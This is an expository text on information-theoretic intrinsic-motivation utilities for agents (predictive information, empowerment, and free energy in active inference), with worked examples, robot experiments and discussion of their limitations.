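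$$\Delta\alpha(a|s) = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\alpha(a|s)\Big[F(s,a) - \sum_{a'}\alpha(a'|s)F(s,a')\Big].$$

Actions with an above-average $F$ become more probable, and the rest become less probable. Evolutionary game theory uses the same equation to describe how strategies that do better than average spread through a population. The factor $1/(n+1)$ makes the changes smaller as learning goes on.

In the two-state sensor example, one action reliably switches the sensor and another leaves it alone. If the policy starts by switching 60% of the time, $F$ is 0.13 for switching and −0.16 for staying, so switching becomes more frequent and the sensor ends up alternating. If it starts at 40%, the signs are reversed and the sensor ends up hardly changing. At exactly 50%, both values are zero, and random fluctuations in the tallies determine which behavior develops. The rule amplifies whatever regularity is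 already there, whether that is a steady wheel or one that reverses at every step.

The rule is also an approximation. A new policy changes how often each sensor value occurs, and the calculation of the gradient ignores this.

### Wheels in a chain

In *Predictive information and emergent cooperativity in a chain of mobile robots*, Der, Güttler and Ay (2008) used a chain of five robots. According to Zahedi and colleagues, Der's team ran the chain at a series of parameter settings and then calculated the predictive information from the recordings. Predictive information was high at the settings where the robots were well coordinated. The team measured coordination indirectly, by how evenly the middle robot spread its time over the arena.

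Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, report that a single sensor was enough to detect the robots' cooperation. The predictive information of one wheel's counter peaked when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to navigate. This makes sense if the neighbours are seen as a source of noise, since a wheel's speed is harder to predict when they pull in all directions than when they roll together.

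In these early experiments, which also included a single robot, one neuron drove each wheel and fed the measured speed back with strength $C$. Predictive information was highest where a wheel had two stable states but an outside disturbance could still tip it from one to the other.

A parameter sweep shows that high predictive information and coordination occur together. Zahedi and colleagues then let the controllers maximise predictive information. They simulated chains of one, three and five robots, each 10 cm across with two wheels, in an empty arena of 8 by 8 metres. Each robot had one controller for both wheels in half of the set-ups, and one for each wheel in the rest. A controller set the desired speed of its wheel or wheels and sensed only the actual speed, sorted into four bins. The controllers did not communicate, so they could affect one another only through the hinges between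 the robots. Each run lasted a million steps, or about 27.5 simulated hours.

Predictive information increased in all six set-ups. A controller with one wheel can reach at most 2 bits and a controller with two wheels at most 4, so Zahedi and colleagues also calculated a value per robot that can be compared across set-ups. They based it on the speeds of both wheels, each sorted into 30 bins, which allows at most 9.81 bits.

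| Predictive information per robot, in bits | 1 robot | 3 robots | 5 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller per robot | 2.60 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| One controller per wheel | 4.01 | 2.25 | 2.39 |

To measure coordination, they divided the arena into 400 patches and calculated the entropy of the middle robot's visits to them, both over the whole run and over a short moving window. This works because a chain can cover ground quickly only if most of its wheels turn the same way. Every set-up eventually covered the whole arena. The five robots with ten separate controllers were the fastest to explore well, followed by the three robots with six. The set-ups with one controller per robot were slower.

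Among chains of the same length, the controllers with higher predictive information also coordinated better. Across different lengths the relation reverses, because a single robot has far more predictive information than a robot in a chain, yet the chains with separate controllers explored sooner. Predictive information therefore can't be a general measure of coordination, and Zahedi and colleagues warn that a rise in it alone doesn't show how behaviour has changed. They also don't report how many runs they repeated, so the small differences between three and five robots are hard to interpret.

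Analysis of the three-robot chain shows why longer chains leave longer unbroken trails. A wheel turning at full speed keeps its direction with a probability of about 0.6. If one controller reverses, the other wheels drag its wheel along, its sensor reading stays the same, and the chain keeps going in the same direction. The whole chain turns around only when about four controllers reverse at once, which has a probability of roughly $0.4^4$, or 1 in 40. In a longer chain, more controllers have to reverse together, so the chain travels further before turning.

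Much of the coordination therefore comes from the mechanics. Learning gives each wheel a mild tendency to keep going, and the hinges combine these tendencies into something like a majority vote. Kubandt, Nowak and colleagues (2019) describe a similar snake-like robot in which a single neuron drives each wheel and the individual wheels settle into self-sustaining cycles. The coordination between its wheels comes entirely from the mechanical coupling. A chain with a fixed 60:40 tendency and no learning would have been a useful control for Zahedi and colleagues, because it would have shown how much coordination persistence alone produces.

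The single robot with two controllers came closest to the maximum, at 1.80 of 2 bits per wheel, and its behaviour supports the concern about idle cycles. While it drives straight, each wheel alternates between a faster and a slower speed that happen to fall in neighbouring bins. From the slower speed, it returns to the faster one 95% of the time and otherwise changes direction. This pattern uses all four bins and is nearly always predictable. The alternation contributes nothing to the robot's travel, but the occasional change of direction helps it explore.

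The result also depends on the number of bins. Zahedi and colleagues tried between 3 and 30 and found less coordination with more than eight. They argue that the strategies are not specific to four bins, since one can split each bin and build an equivalent policy. A good policy therefore exists at a finer resolution, but the rule seems less likely to find it.

Simpler controllers may have done better because the learning rule similarly failed to find better solutions that were available to the more complex ones. A single controller for both wheels can do anything that two separate ones can. Zahedi and colleagues built one by combining the two controllers of the successful single robot, and it kept their high score through another million steps of learning. The same kind of controller had got stuck at a much lower score when it learned from scratch. They suggest that separate control excludes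 many poor local maxima, though they did not prove this. If they are right, "higher coordination with less control" is a finding about the search for high predictive information rather than a property of the utility itself.

### Robots that never settle

A tally such as $p(s)$ is useful only if the long-run frequencies are stable. A robot that keeps developing new behaviour doesn't have stable frequencies, and sorting readings into bins is impractical for a body with many continuous sensors. Martius and colleagues introduced time-local predictive information to deal with both problems. It takes the reading $\tau$ steps ago as given and measures the one-step information within that short window:

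$$I^{\tau} = I(S_t;S_{t-1}\,|\,S_{t-\tau}=s_{t-\tau}).$$

The robot learns a model that predicts each reading from the one before, with some error. If the errors are small and Gaussian, then

$$I^{\tau} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{|\Sigma|}{|D|},$$

where $D$ is the covariance matrix of the errors made in one step and $\Sigma$ is that of the total deviation built up since the start of the window. With one sensor and a window of two steps, the deviation is the latest error plus $L$ times the previous one, where $L$ is the factor by which a small deviation grows in one step. The formula becomes

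$$I^{\tau} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+L^2).$$

Time-local predictive information is zero if deviations die out at once, half a bit if they persist unchanged, and 1.16 bits if they double. Raising it therefore means making the robot more sensitive to small disturbances.

However, Martius and colleagues drop half of the measure, the term for $D$, from the gradient in their update rule, assuming that the controller does not affect the size of the prediction errors. The remaining term increases only variety. Predictability has to come from other sources, mainly the simplicity of the controllers, which they say usually produce well-predictable movement. This seems reasonable for the one-layer networks they use, but their experiments therefore test a closely related measure rather than predictive information itself.

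The difference a short window makes is clearest for a single neuron that feeds its output back to itself:

$$s_t = \tanh(C s_{t-1} + h) + \text{noise}.$$

With $h = 0$, the neuron has two stable values if $C$ is above 1 and one if $C$ is below 1. The same equation gives the magnetisation in the simplest theory of a magnet, where $C = 1$ is the critical point. Maximising ordinary predictive information takes $C$ to slightly above 1, on the ordered side. Maximising the time-local version makes the neuron jump between its two states indefinitely, with $C$ hovering around 1.2. The bias $h$ falls while the reading is positive and rises while it is negative, which weakens the neuron's current state until it jumps to the other.

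This restlessness matters for coordination. Martius and colleagues simulated a flexible ring with 18 joints, the Armband, in which each joint had its own neuron and sensed only its own position. The motors were too weak to hold the ring in a round shape, so it could not roll like a wheel. With $C$ fixed and $h$ at zero, no setting produced substantial movement. When the biases could change, the ring began to roll, but only if they changed fast enough. Over ten runs per setting, the distance travelled in ten simulated minutes rose sharply once the update rate passed a threshold. The ring climbed over an obstacle and reversed at a wall. It stopped when Martius and colleagues switched the updates off and started again when they switched them back on.

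Eighteen neurons produced a coordinated movement without any information about one another, which is probably the most striking result in this line of work. However, it supports the learning rule more than the utility. If the benefit came from having high predictive information, the ring should have kept rolling with the parameters it had reached, but it moved only while the rule was still changing them.

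### The price of an estimate

Zahedi and colleagues could use tables because each controller had only one or two sensors with four bins each. With $n$ sensors and $k$ bins, there are $k^n$ possible joint readings and $k^{2n}$ pairs of successive readings. Ten wheel sensors with four bins each give about a million readings and a trillion pairs. The humanoid robot of Martius and colleagues has 17 joint sensors, which would give 17 billion readings with four bins each. At 50 readings a second, the robot would need eleven years to visit each one once. Because the number of possible readings grows exponentially with the number of sensors, researchers have had to compute the measure on a single sensor, divide the robot among separate controllers, or replace the tables with a model and a local approximation.

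Martius and Olbrich (2015), in *Quantifying Emergent Behavior of Autonomous Robots*, examine in detail a further problem with continuous sensors. The predictive information of a deterministic movement has no definite value, because it increases by $D$ bits each time one halves the bin width, where $D$ is now the number of dimensions of the movement. Noise limits this increase, but the value then depends on the amount of noise. At a fixed resolution, a robot can raise its score by moving more predictably, but also by making larger movements or having less noisy sensors. A comparison between two robots is therefore meaningful only at a stated resolution.

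Martius and Olbrich point out that, because of the role of $D$, a robot that truly maximised predictive information over all its joints would use as many dimensions as it could. It would therefore not walk, because in a regular walk all the joints follow a single rhythm and, in the extreme case, the movement has one dimension. In practice, the algorithms avoid this outcome because they make only local improvements.

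The humanoid fits that description. Martius and colleagues gave it a single controller and let it move for 40 simulated minutes on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar and in a narrow pit. Over short stretches, a few combinations of joint angles accounted for 95% of the variation in its movement. Over longer stretches it took more combinations, because one simple movement gave way to another. The controller's parameters also came to differ between settings, and runs in the same setting ended up similar even when the robot started in a different pose.

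Martius and Olbrich chose a simplified rule for their own experiments because it gives more coherent movements, apparently of low dimension. They recorded a six-legged robot after two, four and eight minutes of learning and found that the complexity of its behaviour increased with learning time. Complexity here means the structure of a movement over time, and the increase does not show whether the robot could do anything useful with it.

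The same arithmetic applies to a group. Two wheels that each behave like the two-state sensor with $q = 0.1$ have a joint predictive information of 1.06 bits if they are independent. If they always move together, it is 0.53 bits, because the second wheel adds no information. Even if perfectly regular, a locked pair would have less predictive information than the independent pair, since it has only two joint readings and cannot exceed 1 bit. A group that maximised predictive information over all its members' sensors would therefore have a reason to keep its members independent. Calculating predictive information for a single member does give a reason to coordinate, because its neighbours are otherwise a source of noise.

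## Empowerment as a utility

Empowerment is the maximum amount of information that an agent's actions could carry to its own future sensor values. It depends only on what the agent could do, so a robot that stands still can have high empowerment even though its predictive information, which depends on what it actually does, is zero.

### The case for keeping options open

Most people would rather be rich than poor, free than imprisoned, and own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They don't form these preferences by working out how their lives would go in each case. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, attribute these preferences to the value of being prepared and treat empowerment as a measure of preparedness.

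*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) applies the idea to organisms in general. The sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank and the money in a bank account have nothing physical in common, but an increase in any of them gives the organism more options. With more sugar, a bacterium lives longer and can reach more places, and a higher-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates. Players of board games such as Othello already use a similar rule of thumb, called mobility, which favours positions with many available moves.

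The evolutionary argument is that selection gives very sparse feedback. One wrong action can kill an animal, and a population can try only a tiny fraction of all possible behaviours. A utility an animal could work out from its immediate surroundings would guide it much sooner. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that such a general drive could act where no specific drive exists yet, and that evolution might later turn it into specific drives where those are useful.

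The argument is persuasive because almost any goal requires some influence over the world, and an agent that can't perceive its influence can't tell whether an action has worked. An agent with zero empowerment can't make a difference that it can perceive. Salge and colleagues treat this as equivalent to death, so an agent that maximises empowerment avoids dying without a separate reward for survival.

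They do not claim to have shown that animals behave this way, and they consider the evidence for their hypotheses inconclusive. They also note that empowerment is the wrong utility when the desired state offers few options, because an agent that maximizes empowerment won't go there. For example, a robot that should spend the night in a locked cupboard will stay outside.

### Definition

Suppose that an agent takes $n$ actions, $A_t^n = (A_t, \ldots, A_{t+n-1})$, and then reads its sensor. Its $n$-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the sequence of actions to that reading:

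$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(S_{t+n};A_t^n).$$

The number of steps $n$ is the horizon. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) shows with a small example that adding up single steps cannot replace a longer horizon. An agent chooses 0 or 1 twice, and the final reading is 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match. If both choices are random, neither alone carries any information about the reading, but together they carry 1 bit.

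This first definition is context-free, meaning that it averages over all the states the world might be in. The state-dependent version fixes the current state $w$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(w) = \max_{p(a_t^n)} I(S_{t+n};A_t^n\,|\,W_t=w).$$

Context-free and state-dependent empowerment can differ greatly. Suppose an electrician wires light switches at random, so that "up" turns the lamp on in half of all rooms and off in the other half. Averaged over rooms, the switch position carries no information about whether the lamp is on, so context-free empowerment is zero. In any particular room, the switch position completely determines whether the lamp is on, so state-dependent empowerment is 1 bit.

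Context-free empowerment cannot exceed the average of the state-dependent values. An agent with partial knowledge of its situation has a value between the two. Klyubin and colleagues use the gain over the context-free value to judge how well an agent's memory captures what matters for its actions, which requires nothing from outside the agent. The context-free version gives one number for the whole world, so only a version that distinguishes situations can guide behaviour.

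### Counting cells

If every action has a definite result, $H(S_{t+n}|A_t^n)$ is zero and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor values the agent can reach. For example, an agent on a grid might sense its own position and, at each step, move north, east, south or west, or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it where it is.

| Position | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
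| In the open | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Beside a wall | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |

There are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 cells to reach, since going north then east ends in the same cell as going east then north. Klyubin and colleagues first used a maze of 10 by 10 cells with a horizon of five steps. Empowerment there ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 cells). Cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, although the calculation covers only five steps. Salge and colleagues note that nobody knows in general when such a local value reflects the wider world, and that it can't reflect anything beyond the horizon.

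The choice of horizon therefore matters. With one step, the centre of a 3-by-3-cell room has the same empowerment as an open field. With two steps it has less, at 3.17 bits against 3.70. With 100 steps, the agent in the maze can reach all 100 cells from any starting cell, so empowerment is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits everywhere and gives no reason to prefer any cell. Salge and colleagues call this indifference of an all-powerful agent the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". Empowerment is also the same everywhere if a sensor records all the agent's past actions, because each action sequence then produces a different reading wherever the agent starts.

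### A box that the agent can push or see

Influence adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can both exert and perceive it. Suppose a box stands in the cell next to the agent, on open ground, and the horizon is two steps. If the agent can push the box and see it, there are 16 possible combinations of its own position and the box's, so its empowerment is 4 bits. If it can push the box but not see it, it can distinguish only 13 results and has 3.70 bits, the same as with no box. If the box can't be moved, it blocks two cells and leaves 11, or 3.46 bits, whether or not the agent can see it.

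Klyubin and colleagues found the same pattern over five steps. Empowerment rose near a box that the agent could push and see, fell near an immovable one, and was the same everywhere if the agent could push the box but not see it.

Chen and Prokopenko link the two ways of losing influence to the two conditional entropies. $H(A_t^n|S_{t+n})$ measures how actions differ in ways the agent can't perceive, such as pushing an invisible box. $H(S_{t+n}|A_t^n)$ measures what the agent perceives but can't control. *Object empowerment driven tool selection for exploration* (2025) uses this dependence on the sensor to measure an agent's potential influence over specific objects, so that the agent learns which tools affect them.

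### Influence that the agent never uses

The distribution $p(a_t^n)$ that attains the capacity is not a description of how the agent behaves. In the corner of the grid, it gives each of the three reachable cells a probability of one third. An agent that maximises empowerment does not wander among those cells at random. It chooses the action that leads, on average, to the states with the highest empowerment:

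$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{w_{t+1}} p(w_{t+1}|w_t,a_t)\,\mathfrak{E}(w_{t+1}).$$

The random distribution is only a way to score each state. The agent therefore walks out of the corner and, with a one-step horizon, has no reason to move again once it is at least one cell away from every wall. From then on it exerts no influence, although its potential influence is 2.32 bits. Klyubin and colleagues describe the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

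One objection to empowerment as a utility is that it rewards hoarding. A person who maximised it would pile up money and never spend it, since spending uses up options. The reply is that empowerment was meant to work only alongside other drives, such as hunger, which would lead the agent to use the options it had accumulated. This seems a fair answer for an animal, though it means that empowerment alone can explain why an agent would seek a good position but not what it would do there.

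Salge and colleagues also distinguish empowerment from curiosity. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but has many options is in a satisfactory state by the empowerment measure, whereas a curious agent would keep exploring.

### Computing empowerment

In a small deterministic world, a computer can try every action sequence and count the different outcomes. With five actions, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten steps.

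When outcomes are noisy, counting is not enough, because different actions can have the same result. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with all actions equally likely and calculates how much the outcomes of each action differ from the average outcome:

$$d(a) = \sum_s p(s|a)\log_2\frac{p(s|a)}{\sum_{a'}p(a')\,p(s|a')}.$$

The algorithm multiplies each probability $p(a)$ by $2^{d(a)}$, rescales the probabilities to sum to one, and repeats. Actions with distinctive outcomes become more probable, and the average of $d$ converges to the capacity. Suppose a lamp is off and the agent can leave it alone or press a faulty switch that lights it half the time. At equal probabilities, $d$ is 0.42 for leaving the lamp and 0.21 for pressing the switch, an average of 0.31 bits. The algorithm shifts probability towards leaving the lamp until the agent presses the switch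 40% of the time. Both values of $d$ are then 0.32 bits, which is the empowerment.

Like predictive information, empowerment is usually infinite in a continuous world without noise. Researchers therefore have to assume some sensor noise and a limit on the strength of the actions, and the result depends on both. Sorting readings into bins also gives a finite value but can create false preferences. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2 and rounds its position to the nearest whole number. It seems to have more options at 1.5 than at 1.0, although the line is the same everywhere.

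The usual shortcut is to treat the channel as linear, with Gaussian noise:

$$S = TA + Z.$$

Here $A$ lists all the actions within the horizon, the matrix $T$ turns them into sensor readings, and $Z$ is noise with a variance of 1 in each direction. One can split such a channel into independent parts, each with its own gain $\sigma_i$. If $P$ is the total power available to the actions and $P_i$ the share that goes to part $i$, then

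$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sum_i P_i\le P}\;\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\sigma_i^2P_i).$$

The best division of power is called water-filling because it resembles water settling over an uneven floor. Each part receives $P_i = \max(0,\ \mu - 1/\sigma_i^2)$, where the water level $\mu$ is chosen so that the shares add up to $P$. With gains of 2 and 1, the stronger part gets all the power until the total reaches 0.75. When the total is 2.75, the parts get 1.75 and 1 and contribute 1.5 and 0.5 bits, so empowerment is 2 bits.

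The effects of small actions are often nearly linear, even though real bodies are not. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024) use this to compute empowerment efficiently in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*. Their method starts from the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, then works out how a small push at each moment would change the later states. This gives the matrix $T$, and the rest is the calculation above with more dimensions. According to *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025), varying how long the agent acts, how long it observes, and the gap between the two reproduces several existing descriptions of control. However, the approximation is of little use for large actions, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to agents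 that interact.

### Plans that react

The definition of $n$-step empowerment assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a light switch works normally or in reverse, and the agent sees the result before it uses the switch. Any plan fixed before the toss lights the lamp half the time, so the choice of plan has no influence on the lamp. An agent that can react to the toss controls the lamp completely and has 1 bit of empowerment.

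In 2013, Salge and colleagues expected that including feedback would make little difference in most settings and would make empowerment much harder to compute. Two of them have since helped develop a version that includes feedback. In *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) report that this version copes better with noise in delicate situations. It also lets an agent carry a solution from a predictable problem over to a noisy and sometimes hostile one, through what they call "empowerment cushioning".

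### Empowerment at scale

Most research on empowerment has used small worlds. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, applied it to much larger ones by estimating how many different skills an agent can carry out from a given state. A skill here is a way of behaving that reacts to what happens, and it has a label $z$. A classifier looks at the starting state $s$ and a later state $s_+$ and assigns a probability $q(z|s,s_+)$ to each label. The average of

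$$\log_2\frac{q(z|s,s_+)}{p(z)}$$

is never more than the empowerment of $s$ when the agent can react. If there were eight equally likely skills and the classifier always recognised the right one, the average would be 3 bits. One policy learns skills that the classifier can tell apart, and a second learns to reach states where this estimate is high. In each run the agent follows the second policy for 100 steps and then carries out a random skill.

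The most demanding test was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft with 17 actions and 22 listed achievements. With no reward from the game, the agent reached seven or eight achievements per run after a billion steps of training, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent with only an intrinsic reward. The agent gathered materials, made tools, and dodged or killed enemies. Early in training it also built shelters from plants and crafting tables. An agent with a reward only for staying alive learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting.

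In simpler simulations, the agent's behaviour depended on the chosen sensor. A four-legged robot in an arena with a ball went to the centre when Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment over the full state, and to the ball when they used only the ball's position. A gripper moved behind a group of blocks and stayed where it could knock them in different directions. Two earlier methods did worse in these tests and barely moved the robot when they used the full state.

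These are the best demonstrations so far that empowerment can produce complex behaviour, but they do not show that empowerment alone is responsible. In Crafter, Ji and colleagues calculated empowerment only over the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because including them would have given the agent a reason to learn skills that harm it. Many of the game's achievements consist of collecting or making things, so calculating empowerment over the inventory probably helps the agent directly with them.

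The training reward also included a term that makes the estimate a valid lower bound on empowerment but discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues phased this term in gradually. The agent reached more than nine achievements without the term and far fewer when it was applied in full from the start. At least part of the success therefore comes from exploration, which empowerment was not meant to provide in the original theory.

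High empowerment estimates can also be misleading. A more flexible classifier raised the four-legged robot's estimated empowerment but made its behaviour worse, because the classifier could recognise skills from tiny differences in movement. Ji and colleagues limited this by adding noise to the classifier's input.

### Stuck on a toy

Belikov argues that an empowerment-seeking agent can become absorbed in any object that is easy to control and has many states, and compares this to addiction to computer games. A switch with 100 settings, any of which the agent can select in one step, offers 6.64 bits. The agent would need a seven-step horizon to have as many options by walking on the open grid. Belikov's own reward measures the influence an agent actually exerts, so his agent would keep flipping the switch, whereas an agent that maximises potential influence would only have to stand next to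 it.

In the pushable box example, Klyubin and colleagues treat the same tendency as a strength, citing an agent's attraction to objects it can manipulate as evidence that empowerment identifies interesting states. Whether this attraction is a strength or a flaw depends on what the object is useful for, which the number of bits doesn't measure.

Belikov doubts that changing the agent can solve the problem, and proposes changing its world instead. If every action uses energy and low energy makes the controls unreliable, then staying with the toy eventually reduces empowerment, so the agent has to leave to recharge. Other agents could also help by disturbing it or competing for the toy, but not if they are predictable or if each stays with its own toy.

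These are proposals for experiments, not results. The energy limit should prevent an agent from staying at the switch forever, but it would not stop the agent from going straight back after recharging. A designer can also exclude the toy from the sensor, as Ji and colleagues do with variables that are controllable but meaningless. This works only if the designer already knows which variables are meaningless.

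### Options and goals

The argument for using empowerment as a utility is that it helps with any goal. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) relies on this claim to assess AI agents without choosing particular tasks. An agent with low empowerment gets stuck in a loop and reaches few states, while one with high empowerment can reach states that achieve a variety of random goals.

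Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, work out how far the connection holds. They consider a robot that assists a person whose goal $G$ it does not know. If $\xi$ is the sequence of states that follows and $\mathfrak{E}$ is the person's empowerment over that sequence, then

$$B \le I(G;\xi) \le \mathfrak{E}.$$

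The middle quantity, goal revelation, is how much information the course of events gives about which goal the person was pursuing. The lower bound $B$ increases with the person's chances of reaching each possible goal. If the person can reach any of four separate goals with certainty, $B$ is 2 bits, so empowerment must be at least 2 bits. Low empowerment therefore shows that some goals are out of reach.

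A person can have high empowerment without being able to reach any goal. In one of their examples, the person has four possible goals and three steps. The robot can either open the way to the goals or give the person a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows $8^3$ sequences, or 9 bits. With the way open, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which gives 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore hand over the board, and the person would reach no goal.

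The board still gives higher empowerment, 6 bits against 2.32, if only the final state counts, as in the original definition, rather than the whole sequence. Although the example is about helping someone else, an agent choosing for itself between a room with the board and a room with the goals would make the same mistake.

Goal revelation is not a safe replacement for empowerment. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals, gets the one they pursue 90% of the time, and otherwise gets neither. If someone rewires the controls so that each goal leads to the other's outcome, the outcome still provides 0.9 bits of information about the goal, but the person never gets what they want. Mutual information is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on which outcome goes with which goal.

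Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, and the state with the most goal revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. However, every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so none was irrelevant like those of the board of switches. They warn that adding outcomes that matter to no goal could reduce the agreement to zero.

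## Utilities with a built-in external target

Giving a person the board of switches raises their empowerment because mutual information counts outcomes regardless of which ones matter. For an organism, some outcomes matter a great deal. Suppose one patient's temperature alternates every hour between 36.5 and 37.5 °C, and another's between 25 and 45 °C. Both records have a one-step predictive information of 1 bit, although the second patient could not survive. Any utility that passes the relabelling test gives both records the same value, because a one-to-one relabelling turns one into the other.

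The main argument for hybrid utilities is that an animal's body could be in many states, but the animal is alive in only a few of them and has to keep returning to those. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, trace the best-known theory behind such utilities to this observation. Anything that persists as a recognisable system must hold itself in a low-entropy configuration against forces that would disperse it, and a utility without preferences does not specify which one.

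Empowerment can favor survival without a separate preference for it, because a dead agent has no influence and so has zero empowerment. But it accounts only for harm that removes options within the horizon. It gives no reason to prefer good health to poor health if the agent can control both. Ji and colleagues handled this in Crafter through their choice of sensor. A preference for being healthy and fed would instead put the same knowledge directly into the utility.

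Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed to explain the brain, puts such preferences into the agent's generative model, a set of probabilities for what the agent will sense and for the hidden states of the world that cause those sensations. Preferences take the form of expectations. A fish's model might give a high probability to being in water, so lying on a beach is very surprising, and the fish can reduce the surprise by wriggling back into the water. "Expect" and "believe" refer here only to these probabilities, not to conscious thought.

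### Variational free energy

The surprise of a sensor value $s$ is $-\log_2 p(s)$, where $p(s)$ is its probability under the agent's model. Calculating it exactly means adding up the contributions of every possible state of the world, which is usually too much work. The agent instead keeps an approximate belief $q(w)$ about the state of the world $w$ and calculates the variational free energy

$$F = \sum_w q(w)\log_2\frac{q(w)}{p(s,w)}.$$

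One can split the joint probability $p(s,w)$ in two ways. Writing it as $p(w|s)\,p(s)$ gives

$$F = D\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w|s)\big) - \log_2 p(s).$$

Since a divergence is never negative, $F$ is never less than the surprise. The two are equal when $q$ is the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Writing the joint probability as $p(s|w)\,p(w)$ instead gives

$$F = \underbrace{D\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{complexity}} - \underbrace{\sum_w q(w)\log_2 p(s|w)}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

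Complexity measures how far the agent's new belief is from its belief before the reading, and accuracy measures how well the new belief accounts for the reading.

Suppose a fish's model gives a 10% chance that a pike is near. A shadow appears 90% of the time if there is a pike and 20% of the time if there isn't, and the fish sees a shadow. If it keeps its old belief, the complexity is zero and the accuracy is −2.10 bits, so $F$ is 2.10 bits. If it becomes certain that there is a pike, the accuracy improves to −0.15 bits but the complexity is 3.32 bits, so $F$ rises to 3.47 bits. $F$ is lowest when the fish believes there is a one-in-three chance of a pike, which is the answer from Bayes' rule. Its value there is 1.89 bits, which equals the surprise of seeing a shadow.

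Perception reduces $F$ by changing the belief, and action reduces it by changing what the agent senses. A stranded fish can correctly believe that it is on a beach, but its surprise will stay high until it moves back to the water.

Variational free energy differs from thermodynamic free energy, which is an amount of energy, in joules, that limits how much work a physical system can do. Variational free energy is measured in bits and depends on the agent's model, so two fish in identical water can have different values. The two share a name because both formulas subtract an entropy from an energy-like term, and Chen and Prokopenko note that any quantity of this form can be called a free energy. They also see an indirect link to energy use through Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit and so suggests that lower complexity should save energy. But variational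 free energy does not compare the information an agent gains with the energy it uses.

### Expected free energy

To choose an action, an agent needs a score for readings that it does not have yet. The expected free energy of an action $a$ is

$$G(a) = \underbrace{D\big(p(S|a)\,\|\,p^*(S)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{H(S|W,a)}_{\text{ambiguity}},$$

where $p^*$ is the preferred distribution of sensor values. The agent favours actions with a low $G$. Risk and ambiguity are the two parts that Biehl and colleagues distinguish, the divergence from the preferred outcomes and the uncertainty that knowing the state of the world would leave. Ambiguity is higher in fog than in clear air.

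If we write the risk out as $-H(S|a) - \mathbb{E}\log_2 p^*(S)$ and combine the two entropies, the same quantity becomes

$$G(a) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\log_2 p^*(S)}_{\text{pragmatic value}} - \underbrace{I(S;W|a)}_{\text{epistemic value}}.$$

Pragmatic value is high when the agent expects to get what it prefers, and epistemic value is high when it expects to learn a lot about the world from the reading. An agent that minimises $G$ maximises their sum. This is the earlier sum of a reward and an information term, where the reward is the logarithm of the preferred probability and the information term has a weight of 1. Sharpening the preference has the same effect as lowering the weight on information.

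Suppose an agent can receive two possible readings and choose between two actions with equal ambiguity. It predicts that action A will give the first reading 90% of the time and the second 10%, and that action B will give each reading half the time.

| Preferred distribution | Risk of A, in bits | Risk of B, in bits | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.74 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.53 | 0 | B |
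| (0.1, 0.9) | 2.54 | 0.74 | B |

With natural logarithms, the risks in the first row are 0 and 0.51 nats, and those in the second are 0.37 and 0.

The agent's predictions are the same in every row, so the target alone determines whether the agent takes the more predictable action. The agent switches from B to A when the preferred probability of the first reading passes about 0.72.

If each state of the world produces one definite reading, there is no ambiguity, and the second form of $G$ shows that the agent gives up 0.53 bits of information about the world by choosing A over B. But under the first preference, B's pragmatic value is 1.27 bits lower than A's, so A is better overall by 0.74 bits.

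### Putting other utilities into the same scheme

Biehl and colleagues separated the components of the active inference framework and found that other objectives fit it as well as expected free energy does. Expected free energy would seem to be the only suitable objective if it followed from variational free energy, as papers on active inference sometimes say it does.

They separate the agent's predictions from the way it scores them. The agent uses its past readings and actions to predict what would follow from every possible sequence of future actions. These predictions cover its sensor values, the states of the world and the unknown parameters that govern both. Any function that uses these predictions to score a sequence of actions can serve as the utility.

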